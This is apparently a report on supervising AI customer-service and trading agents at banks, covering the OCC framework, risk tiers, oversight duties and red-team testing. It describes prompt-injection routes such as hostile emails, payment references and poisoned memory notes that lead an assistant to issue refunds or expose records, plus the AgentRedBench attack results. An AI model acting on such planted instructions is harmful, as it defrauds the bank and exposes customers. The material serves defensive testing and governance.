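The framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November is a sensible guide to what a full entry contains. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the example assistant, the entry might look like this:

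| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their own accounts and refund mistaken fees. Not for credit decisions or investment advice |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name, and a named deputy |
| Supplier and version | The supplier, the exact model version and the version of the bank's own instructions |
| Data | Account records, incoming emails, and anything the assistant stores between conversations |
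| Permissions | Read account records; request refunds of up to $200. No other payments and no changes to customer details |
| Means of suspension | On-call staff revoke the assistant's key to the refund software, or take it offline and send customers to the telephone queue. Date of the last drill |
| Risk tier and approval | The tier, the date of approval and the people who gave it |

Most of these fields are similar to those in an inventory kept under SR 11-7. The main additions are permissions and the means of suspension, because a scorecard has no access keys to revoke. A bank may be able to switch off purchased software only through an administrator setting, or the supplier may control the switch. The bank should find out which applies before an incident, and should treat a system it cannot switch off itself as riskier.

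Some inventory fields contain only what the supplier has told the bank. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a test of when language models' knowledge ends. For 2026 models, it ended three to six months earlier than the vendors had stated. An assistant with that gap could misinform customers about a recent change in the law while its inventory entry looked correct. The inventory can usefully mark which facts the bank has checked and which it has taken on trust.

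Stored memory also belongs in the entry because it can remain after a system is suspended. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a trading agent receives an altered headline on Day 1 and stores a favourable view of the company, then buys shares on Day 3 and more on Day 5. If the bank's assistant kept notes on customers, a hostile email could add a false note that a customer has standing approval for refunds. Restarting the assistant would not remove the note, and staff could delete it only if they knew where it was stored.

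### What the OCC tells its examiners

The OCC issued the examiner framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance on model risk left out, and its sixteen components fall under six pillars:

- **Purpose:** the actions that the system may take.
- **Risk:** the consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose.
- **Control:** the means of preventing unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
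- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- **Resilience:** the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures while critical business continues.
- **Assurance:** evidence that the controls still work.

Cybersecurity comes under both control and resilience, so an examiner who follows the framework will look at how the bank keeps attackers out and what happens once one gets in.

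The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, and it sets no enforceable standards for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework will probably influence banks anyway. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, and a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. The OCC plans to update the document regularly, so a bank that copies its wording into internal policy will have to keep revising the policy.

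The OCC's most useful idea is that AI uses with more serious potential consequences should be managed more strictly. It says a bank may classify a use case by those consequences, by how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and by the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the AI. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

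Even a simple program with a payment key can need strict controls, because an attacker who takes it over can steal money. This may surprise a model validator, who is used to giving complex models more scrutiny because their errors are harder to find.

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could affect the classification: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions, and interdependencies with other systems. A bank should also consider who can supply text that the system reads. Two assistants with identical permissions face very different risks if one reads only internal memos and the other opens email from anyone.

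With nine or ten factors, people are tempted to add up scores, which can undermine the OCC's point. Suppose a bank scores each of the nine from 1 to 3. A simple payments agent might get 3 for consequence, reversibility, impact and autonomy, and 1 for the other five, for a total of 17. An advanced drafting tool that reads confidential files might get 1 for those first four, 3 for data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, and 2 for permissions and interdependencies. Its total is also 17, so the bank would put both in the same tier.

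It is better to start by asking what is the worst this system could do, if an attacker controlled it, before somebody stopped it. The answer sets the lowest tier the bank will accept, and the remaining factors can only raise the tier.

### Three versions of the assistant

The example bank could deploy its assistant in one of three forms. The assistant could draft replies that staff edit and send, answer customers itself with read-only access to account records, or both answer customers and issue refunds.

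| | Drafting for staff | Answering customers, read-only | Issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get text in front of it | Staff, and anyone whose email they ask it to answer | Any customer, and anyone who emails the bank | The same as for the read-only version |
| What a successful attack achieves | A false or harmful draft | A false answer, or the exposure of account records | Either of those, or a payment of up to $200 each time |
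| Whether the bank can undo it | Yes, until someone sends the draft | It can correct an answer but cannot recall exposed records | It can recover some refunds, but a fraudster may have moved the money |
| Human involvement | A person approves every reply | Staff monitor the system and can intervene | Staff monitor the system and approve unusual refunds |
| Risk tier | Low | Middle | High |

The fourth row of the table uses a distinction from the OCC framework. With a human "in the loop", someone reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. With a human "on the loop", someone watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank should claim either only if it is true of the system in daily use. Reviewing 50,000 drafts a day at 30 seconds each takes about 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight hours on nothing else. If the bank assigns only ten people,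 most drafts will go out unread, and the drafting version will in effect be answering customers directly.

Read-only access can also be high risk, depending on which accounts the assistant can open. If it can open only the account of the customer who has logged in, a fraudster who takes control of it sees only their own balance. If it can open every account and relies on its instructions to pick the right one, the same attack could expose other customers' records. The read-only version would then belong in the high tier, arguably above a refund tool with tighter access, because the bank can compensate a customer for a lost payment but cannot undo the disclosure of their address.

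Suppose the bank adds one line of code that limits total refunds to $20,000 a day. The largest possible daily loss from refunds falls from $10 million to $20,000. But the assistant still reads emails from strangers and has access to account records, so the cap alone is not a reason to move it out of the high tier.

Tiers are useful only if they lead to different testing and controls. In the low tier, the owner might test the system against a standard checklist. In the middle tier, independent validators and a red team would test it before release. The high tier would add limits on what the system can do on its own, a rehearsed shutdown and more frequent testing. Three tiers are enough for most banks. If a bank put all "chatbots" in one tier, all three versions of the assistant would get the same treatment, which would waste effort on the drafting tool or leave the refund tool too loosely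 controlled.

The tier applies only to the use case that was approved. If an engineer gives the read-only assistant a tool for issuing refunds, it becomes a high-tier system, even if the model, supplier and displayed name stay the same.

### The same assistant under other frameworks

Unlike the US federal agencies, the British and Canadian supervisors kept language models within model risk management.

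The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023 and amended it in April 2026. The 2023 text covered banks approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so an assistant that writes to customers can count as one. Banks tier their models by materiality, meaning roughly how much depends on the model, and by complexity, which for AI can include how hard the model is to explain. Complexity could therefore raise the tier of even the drafting version, so an international bank might rate the same tool low in New York and medium in London. The PRA also expects a bank to name a senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework.

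Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal supervisor, wrote it for insurers as well as banks, and the guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. All three versions of the assistant would therefore need a risk rating. Institutions may consider autonomy when they assign the rating, which would distinguish the refund version from the drafting version much as the OCC's factors do.

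The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) released an AI Supervisory Framework on 16 September to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), though most of the largest have national charters and answer to the OCC. The framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It also covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by mid-November the states were making AI part of routine supervision. A small state bank or licensed payments company with a refund assistant should expect questions about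 it.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it keep an inventory of their AI systems and assign responsibility for switching off any that do not work as intended. NIST lets them decide how much risk to tolerate, so the framework would not put the three assistants into tiers. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the US Treasury issued a version for finance, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, in February 2026. TCM Bank's *Treasury releases two AI resources* says this version includes practical tools for evaluating use cases and managing risks across the life of a system.

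A bank that answers to several of these authorities should record the facts behind each tier as well as the tier itself, including what the assistant can spend, whose records it can open and who approves its actions. Staff can then work out a British, Canadian or American rating from the same entry, instead of reassessing the assistant for each supervisor.

### Should the bank extend model risk management or build a separate programme?

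Both sides agree that language models need controls but disagree about whether those controls should build on model risk management or form a separate programme that relies mainly on continuous monitoring.

One argument for extending banks' existing model risk management to deployed AI is that model validators already have the standing to keep a system out of use, an authority that a new team could need years to win. In *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, Gallagher and Kisiala, consultants at True North Partners, show how the extension could work. Software tests each reply before the customer sees it. If a reply fails, the software keeps it for review and generates a better one. Other software tracks drift and flags any measure that crosses a threshold. Gallagher and Kisiala present this monitoring as part of a wider approach that still includes validation.

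Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely. Ren and colleagues treat trading agents as models too, arguing that a firm must answer the same questions about them as about any other model.

The OCC gives this side some support. It tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category", because AI introduces or changes risks within categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This makes sense for reporting, since a mistaken refund is an operational loss whether a clerk or an AI assistant pays it. If the bank counted the two in different reports, its board might never see the total.

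The opposing argument is that model validation is the wrong check for an agent. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor blog post, points out that the April guidance defines a model as something that produces estimates, whereas agents produce actions. A validator can check whether an estimate is accurate, but for an action the bank needs to know whether it was authorised, whether it can be reversed and how large it can get. In criticising the April guidance, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) also raises the concern that banks are already embedding AI in lending and trading.

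Ren and colleagues want to keep agents within model risk management, but they also provide some of the best evidence that it would need to change. In their account, existing controls on algorithms and models assume that the logic behind a decision is written down, that the system's state is in the firm's own books, and that a validated version behaves the same way until somebody makes a controlled change. Agents break all three assumptions, because their explanations may not match why they acted, an attacker can corrupt their memories, and their behaviour is not reliably repeatable. The other camp puts monitoring first for these reasons.

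The two professions can also interpret the same event differently. Under Gallagher and Kisiala's scheme, a reply that fails its test is a quality problem, and generating another one is a sensible remedy. To a security analyst, the failed reply may be the first sign of an attack. Generating another reply gives the hostile email a second chance to work, so the analyst would rather stop the conversation and examine the email.

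The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Roval AI accepts that roles, accountability, policies and the independence of audit carry over to agents, and would add something like a steering committee. The OCC's position is in between. Morrison Foerster summarise it as saying that some principles of model risk management may be instructive, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how fast a system changes, how unpredictable it is and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

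The OCC's advice on risk categories also does not determine who should do the work. Banks have specialist teams for card fraud even though it is a kind of operational risk, and they can likewise have specialists in attacks on language models.

Neither side offers loss figures from banks organised in the two ways, so the choice depends on the tasks themselves. The most sensible arrangement seems to be one inventory and one approval decision, with separate specialists for validation and security. Two inventories would soon differ, and two approvals would let a project manager present the first one granted as sufficient. But a single team would need people who can judge statistical tests, break into systems and respond to alarms at night, and few banks will find all of them in their validation department. Monitoring also cannot replace the approval decision, because an alarm goes off only after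 an attack has begun.

### Dividing the duties

Banks usually organise risk work in three lines of defence. The business that takes a risk manages it, independent risk staff challenge the business, and internal audit checks both. Ren and colleagues assign development to the first line and independent validation to the second, while the lines share monitoring. Audit and incident review belong to the third line and to supervisors.

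Security teams don't fit neatly into this scheme because their engineers build guardrails, which is first-line work, and their red teams attack those guardrails, which is a form of challenge. The people who test a guardrail should therefore not report to the person who built it.

For the example bank, the duties could look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory entry accurate | Use-case owner | Security, against live keys and network logs |
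| Set the risk tier | Owner proposes it | Model validation confirms it; security may raise it |
| Test accuracy and fitness for the stated use | Model validation | Audit, on a sample |
| Attack the system with permission | Security's red team | Model validation reviews the test design |
| Grant and remove permissions | Security, at the owner's request | Audit, on a sample |
| Watch the live system | Owner for errors and complaints; security for attacks | Model validation reviews the trends |
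| Suspend the system | Owner or security, acting alone | Audit, afterwards |
| Return it to service | Model validation and security must both agree | Audit, afterwards |

The last two tasks have different rules on purpose. Either team should be able to suspend the assistant without waiting for the other, because a late suspension may leave the bank with hundreds of refunds to pay, while a needless one only makes telephone queues longer for a few hours. Restarting the assistant is rarely as urgent, so the bank can wait for two signatures.

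The owner comes from the business and is accountable for the whole use case, including the weaknesses that remain after testing. The owner should be one person, because a committee can lose track of a system without any of its members noticing. A good test, from an American Banker commentary on SR 26-2, is whether the bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". The recorded name is often out of date because people change jobs. Linking the inventory to the personnel system would flag each entry whose owner has left.

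Owners also have a reason to play down risk, because a higher tier delays the launch. The owner in the table can therefore propose a tier but not make the final decision.

Auditors need evidence that does not come from the assistant. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below internal logs, repeat tests and inspection of the model, with confirmation from outside parties at the top. They propose a test that suits the example bank well. An auditor picks one refund and tries to reconstruct it from records alone, including what the assistant read, which tools it called, what it produced and whether anyone intervened. None of the studies they surveyed recorded everything needed for this, so the bank should check early whether its own records do.

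A small bank won't have four departments for these roles, so one person can hold two of them, or the bank can hire an outside firm for the red-team work, as long as nobody approves their own system. The OCC tells examiners to take a bank's size and complexity into account.

### How gaps appear

Most gaps arise when people make reasonable decisions separately and nobody checks how they combine. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon connecting the assistant to the tool that changes postal addresses, so that it can help customers who have moved house. The inventory still lists only account records and refunds, and the red team works from the inventory, so it tests only those. A fraudster can now persuade the assistant to change a customer's address and then order a replacement card to the new address, which could cost far more than $200.

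The security team can find AI systems missing from the inventory by comparing it with the keys and permissions actually in use. If the bank finds 140 live keys for AI systems and the inventory accounts for 119, it has covered 85% of them and should assign an owner to each of the other 21 or revoke it. This percentage somewhat overstates coverage, because AI features inside purchased software may have no key of their own.

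Several teams can also review a system without anyone examining the part that matters. For example, the supplier of the bank's case-management software might add an AI feature that summarises complaints. Procurement checked the supplier two years ago, and security reviewed the hosting when the bank bought the software. Model validation sees the feature as a text tool outside the April guidance and assumes that security is responsible for it, while security assumes that validation is responsible for anything called a model. The head of complaints sees that the supplier is approved and switches the feature on.

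Each team can produce a document showing that it did its job, but the approvals refer to the product by name, and the product has changed. A sign-off should state which version and permissions the reviewer examined and what the reviewer left out. The bank can also refuse to activate a feature until every task in the table above has a named owner. This will annoy people who want to try a new summary tool, so a quick route for low-tier features would help.

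Connections between systems are even easier to miss. If those summaries go to the refund assistant, an instruction hidden in a complaint can end up in the summary and reach a system that can issue refunds. The bank may have put the summary tool in the low tier because the tool itself cannot pay anyone. A tool that feeds text to a higher-tier system should be in that system's tier unless ordinary software limits what can pass between them, for example by allowing only a complaint category from a fixed list.

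Deciding in advance who owns each connection is worth doing because finding the fault afterwards is hard. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Two owners who each blame the other's system may therefore have no quick way to find out who is right.

Some agents that contact the bank will belong to outsiders, such as a customer who uses one to complain about a fee. The OCC framework includes outside agents that use a bank's channels under operational resilience. The bank cannot list every such agent or learn who built it, but it can give outside agents no more trust than an email from a stranger and make the owner of each channel responsible for what arrives there.

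## Testing before release

A credit scorecard's average error on past applicants predicts its error on next month's applicants fairly well until the data drifts. A red team looks for the inputs on which an AI assistant performs worst, so the team's attack success rate predicts losses poorly.

A single failure also matters more in a security test than in an accuracy test. One misjudged applicant in 1,000 barely changes a scorecard's average error, but one email that produces an undeserved refund is a serious finding because a fraudster can reuse it. The assistant needs both kinds of test, since it may resist every attack and still misquote fees to honest customers.

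### Who attacks the assistant, and through which text

Testers should start with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. Without a threat model, testers tend to try the attacks they already know.

NIST publishes a common vocabulary for this work. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December, so details may change.

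The draft builds on a March 2025 edition, in which NIST (2025) distinguished four goals an attacker may have: to stop other people from using a system (availability), make it act for the attacker (integrity), extract restricted information (privacy), or get round the owner's limits on what it may produce (misuse). The 2025 edition also lists what attackers can control. A customer in the chat has "query access", meaning they can send the model messages and see its replies. Someone who writes a document the model will later read has "resource control". Control of the training data or the model itself is mostly a concern with suppliers and insiders.

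For the example assistant, the threat model might start like this:

| Attacker | What they control | What they want | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in the chat | Their own messages | A refund the bank does not owe | Integrity |
| Outsider who emails the bank | Emails and attachments | A refund, or another customer's records | Integrity or privacy |
| Anyone who sends a customer money | The payment reference in the account record | The same | Integrity or privacy |
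| Prankster | Chat messages | An offensive reply to publish | Misuse |
| Extortionist | A flood of long messages | A stalled service that the bank will pay to restore | Availability |
| Dishonest employee | The assistant's instructions and filters | A hidden exception that approves refunds | Integrity |

The sender of a payment writes its reference, so a one-cent transfer can put a stranger's text into the assistant's input. This is easy to overlook because the bank thinks of account records as its own data.

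Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe seven types of attacker and warn that one person may combine several. A fraudster could use the chat to learn how the assistant talks about refunds, then write an email in the same style. Testers who treat each row of the table as a separate exercise would miss such a combined attack. Testers should also look for harm to other customers, because NIST points out that instructions planted in a document often harm the system's legitimate user.

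The threat model should also set limits on each attacker's knowledge, money and number of attempts, so that testers know when they have finished. Most of the examples below use an outside fraudster with one account, no inside knowledge and time to send 100 emails.

### Choosing the testers and the target

People are good at inventing attacks, and software can then produce thousands of variations of them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, Google's researchers report that they found their first successful attacks by hand, then automated the work to test many more situations and adapt the attacks to each defence.

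Human testers remain hard to replace. The human red team in the study by Nasr and colleagues, whose members competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, succeeded in every scenario. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a fraudster emailing a bank cannot do, so the result slightly understates the strength of the defences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse a larger public contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and every model failed at least once.

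Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) likewise conclude in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that automation should support human experts. The bank could sensibly start by having people look for new ideas, then use software to vary each one, and finally return the near misses to the people.

The bank must also decide whether to test the model or the whole system. Tests of the model alone are cheap and help in choosing a supplier, but they leave out the bank's own filters, permissions and refund software. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Before deciding on release, the bank therefore needs to test the complete assistant on a copy of its systems with invented customers and money. Testers can then count successful attacks in the refund ledger, which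 is more reliable than judging from the assistant's replies. They should also repeat some attacks with the filters switched off, because even if the filters stop every attack, the bank needs to know how the model behaves when a filter fails.

Fixed attacks are useful for comparing two versions of a system, but a release decision requires adaptive attacks. For a high-tier system, the testers should know which defences are in place and have time to work around them.

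### AgentRedBench

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) tested agents that work with office software, in a situation close to the example bank's. An honest user makes an ordinary request, such as updating a customer note and emailing a summary to the account owner. The agent reads from products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce to carry out the request, and one item contains text that an attacker planted. The researchers built imitations of 24 such products, so the agents sent no real emails.

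The 215 scenarios exploit whatever the user left unspecified, rather than using blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, which leading models resist fairly well. If the user asks for a reply without naming a recipient, for example, the planted text may suggest one. When the user set an explicit limit, such as "update only the description", attempts to exceed it worked at most 2% of the time on any model.

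A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the planted text. It had up to five attempts per scenario and received feedback after each one from a judge, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5. With no guard in place, the results were as follows, with partial successes included:

| Model under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| Three versions of GPT-5.4 | 63.7% to 72.6% |
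| Three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models | 78.6% to 81.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |

These rates are too high to apply to ordinary office work, because the researchers started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had worked at least once. They acknowledge this and rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the selection also biases the ranking against Haiku, and may explain part of its 47-point gap with Sonnet.

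The researchers then added AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each item before the agent does and withholds any that look hostile. They tried it on three models, using scenarios in which an attack had already worked without it:

| Model under attack | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

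In a separate detection test, AgentRedGuard detected 132 of 133 planted texts, while four freely available guards each detected between 0 and 13. None of the four had been trained on this kind of attack, so the comparison favours AgentRedGuard.

The reduction is large, but the researchers measured it by replaying the same planted text with the guard on, so the attacker could not adapt to the guard. AgentRedGuard had also been trained on attacks written by Claude models, and it missed about one in seven attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini. Both researchers work for StackOne, which sells software that connects agents to business products. A bank considering such a guard should have its own red team attack it.

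AgentRedGuard seems to reduce the agents' usefulness only slightly. It withheld none of 110 realistic harmless items and one of 404 artificial ones, and it typically added 39 milliseconds per item. However, the paper doesn't report how many of the users' tasks the agents completed with the guard on. This matters because a withheld item may contain something the user needs. For example, if a customer forwards an email with planted text in it, the guard may block the customer's complaint along with the attack.

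The paper also tests whether persistence and adaptation help the attacker. On 96 scenarios, a single planted text succeeded 55.2% of the time. Three tries with the same text raised this to 68.8%, and three tries with revisions raised it to 77.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from revising runs from −4 to +21 percentage points, so this experiment does not establish that revising helped. Three tries are very few, though. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, some defences failed only after more than 200 rounds.

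### What a clean test allows

Suppose testers run 1,000 randomly chosen conversations through the assistant and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 150 failures a day at 50,000 conversations a day. The true number may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 150.

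The same bound applies to AgentRedGuard's record on harmless items. It raised no false alarms in 110 items, which Dingeto and Leeney state is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, the guard would wrongly withhold 1,350 emails a day if the assistant read one email per conversation.

When a test has a few failures, only the numerator changes, to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 11.8 for six. The red team that obtained six refunds from 200 doctored emails measured a 3% success rate, but the true rate for such emails could be nearly 6% (11.8/200).

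Showing that a failure rate is low takes many tests. To show that the assistant fails less than once a day, the bank would need 150,000 conversations without a failure, which is three days of its full traffic. The tests must also be independent. If 1,000 test emails are rewordings of 20 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the bank has in effect run 20 tests and the upper bound is about 15%.

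### Attackers who keep trying

An attack that works with chance p on each try succeeds at least once in k independent tries with chance

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. A fraudster who sends 100 emails is therefore more likely than not to succeed at least once, even if the test report shows an attack success rate of only 1%.

This formula and the 3/n bound rest on the same calculation. After 1,000 clean tests, the bank cannot rule out an attack success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean result therefore gives the bank little assurance against an attacker who tries as often as the testers did.

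Large values of k are realistic. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) describes an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in which investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by AI agents over four and a half days. Those actions were not all separate attempts at one attack, but if a fraudster could make that many attempts, an attack that works once in 25,000 tries would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

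The formula applies to the success rate of one particular attack, and using an average over many attacks can mislead. In AgentRedBench, the average success rate for a single try was 55.2%. With that average, the formula gives 91% after three tries, but the measured rate was 68.8%. Some planted texts worked almost every time and others almost never, so repetition added less than the average suggests. CAISI's initial experiments at NIST showed a similar pattern, with repeated attempts raising average success from 57% to 80%.

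Both calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, so neither covers attacks that the testers never thought of. If all 1,000 test emails had their instructions in the body, the result doesn't measure the risk from instructions in attachments or payment references. In the CAISI experiments, the existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while newly devised ones reached 81%. A confidence interval around the 11% would have been accurate for the old attacks but would have greatly understated the risk from the new ones.

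More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Testers can reduce this problem by testing every attack route in the threat model and bringing in people who did not build the system. NIST cautions that evaluations may still miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

### Writing release criteria

A usable release criterion specifies a bad outcome, a particular attacker or user, the rate the bank will tolerate, and the evidence needed to show that the assistant meets that rate. It needs a tolerated rate because perfect guardrails are unachievable for many of the bank's rules. A criterion such as "the assistant must be secure against prompt injection" cannot be tested. The bank should set its criteria before testing begins, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets.

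For the example assistant, the criteria might include these:

| Outcome to prevent | Attacker or user | Tolerated rate | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund above $200 | Anyone | None | Review of the refund software and a test of every route to a payment |
| An undeserved refund | Outside fraudster with one account and 100 emails | 10% of campaigns | No success in 30 campaigns |
| Disclosure of another customer's records | Logged-in customer with 50 messages | 1% of campaigns | No success in 300 campaigns |
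| Refusal of an honest request | Ordinary customers | 0.5% of conversations | At most four refusals in 2,000 conversations |

A campaign is everything one attacker tries within the stated budget. The bank could instead set a maximum success rate per email, but keeping the fraudster's chance of succeeding within 100 emails below 10% would require a rate of about one in 950. Showing that would take roughly 2,850 test emails with no successful attack. Thirty campaigns of 100 emails use about as many emails, but they let testers learn from each failure as a real fraudster would, and the result doesn't depend on every email having the same chance of success. To be independent, the campaigns should start from different ideas and ideally use different testers.

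The bank should work out what it would cost to tolerate success in 10% of campaigns. Suppose 50 fraudsters a year each run one campaign, and the bank stops each successful attack after 20 refunds, or $4,000. Five successes would then cost about $20,000 a year. The bank may accept that loss on refunds, but it should set a much stricter limit for attacks on customers' records.

The bank should not release an assistant while testers know of an attack that works reliably, even if the overall attack success rate is within the tolerated limit. Two assistants might each pay out on one test email in 200, a success rate of 0.5%. The first has a small chance of paying out on any email, while the second always pays out on one particular email and never on the other 199. A fraudster who finds that email can use it repeatedly. Testers should therefore rerun every successful attack, perhaps 20 times, to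 identify the reliable ones.

If the assistant fails a criterion, the bank can fix the weakness and test again, release a version with fewer permissions, or drop the project. Loosening the criterion is sometimes reasonable, but the people who approve the system, not its builders, should make that decision and record why.

### Turning findings into regression tests

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. When the red team finds a working attack, it should save the exact text, the versions of the model and instructions, the permissions in force, and the number of reruns that succeeded. It should also write variants that exploit the same cause in other ways, because a fix that blocks only the original wording will fail on some of them. If the original attack hid an instruction in an email footer, the variants might place it in a signature, a quoted message or an attachment.

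Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart, which for the footer attack could be a real complaint with a long legal disclaimer at the bottom. The assistant passes the test only if it ignores the planted instruction and answers the complaint.

One clean run proves little here too, because the assistant's replies vary. If the old attack has started to work again one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching it. By the formula for repeated attempts, 29 runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The bank can then rerun the whole collection after each update.

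Engineers will adjust the assistant until it passes these tests, so a perfect score soon stops being evidence of how it would handle new attacks. The bank should keep some attacks hidden from the engineers. Dingeto and Leeney do this on a larger scale. They keep their scenarios private, withhold about a fifth of them even from people who ask for detailed results, and replace that fifth with each major version.

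### Signs of a weak test

Suppliers often present a low attack success rate on a public test set. The developers of the model or guard may have trained on that set, deliberately or by accident, and it may have little to do with banking. Srivastava and colleagues recommend testing a bank's chatbot with questions specific to banking, and warn against comparing success rates between different applications. Their review also describes a Chinese test set that exposed weaknesses English ones had missed, so a bank with Spanish-speaking customers should run attacks in Spanish.

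A report should state how many times the testers tried each attack. Srivastava and colleagues note that the success rate can change from one session to the next, so trying each attack only once may miss weaknesses.

Many reports also leave out harmless requests that the system blocked. In AgentRedBench, a guard from the company ProtectAI flagged 13.6% of harmless items but only 9.8% of attacks. If the assistant read one email per conversation, that guard would withhold about 6,800 harmless emails a day. Yet it would rank best of the four older guards in a report that covered only attacks.

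Some tests record zero successful attacks because the test software is broken. In an early run of AgentRedBench, 75 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash models never reached their target because a length limit had cut off the attacking model's output. Counting these as successful resistance would have made some of the weakest models look much safer. Testers can guard against this by first turning the defences off and checking that an attack that ought to succeed does so.

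A perfect score can also result from a flaw in the test. Dingeto and Leeney built a version of their guard that read the user's request alongside each item, and it seemed to catch every attack without a false alarm. When they paired harmless items with requests from the attack scenarios, the guard flagged 80% of the harmless items. It had learned to recognise requests from the attack set, which would not help against a real fraudster.

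## Limiting what the system can read and do

Red-team testing will miss some attacks, so the bank also has to limit what a successful attacker gains. Most of these limits are ordinary access controls, which work even if the language model fails to detect a hostile email.

### A separate identity for each agent

An agent needs an account to use other systems, and the quickest way to get it working is to give it an employee's login or a key that another program already uses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability, because the records no longer show who carried out a transaction. The post draws on public comments on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

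Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May, according to an announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The trade publication TechInformed reports that the guidance recommends that operators give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keep a registry of trusted agents.

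The example assistant should therefore have its own identity, separate from its test copy and from the drafting tool that uses the same language model. Staff can then revoke the assistant's access without stopping the drafting tool.

An agent with a separate identity can still be misused. The guidance describes a "confused deputy", where someone with few permissions manipulates a trusted agent into doing something they could not do themselves. The logs look normal because the action runs under the agent's name. Each refund record should therefore also identify the customer and conversation behind it.

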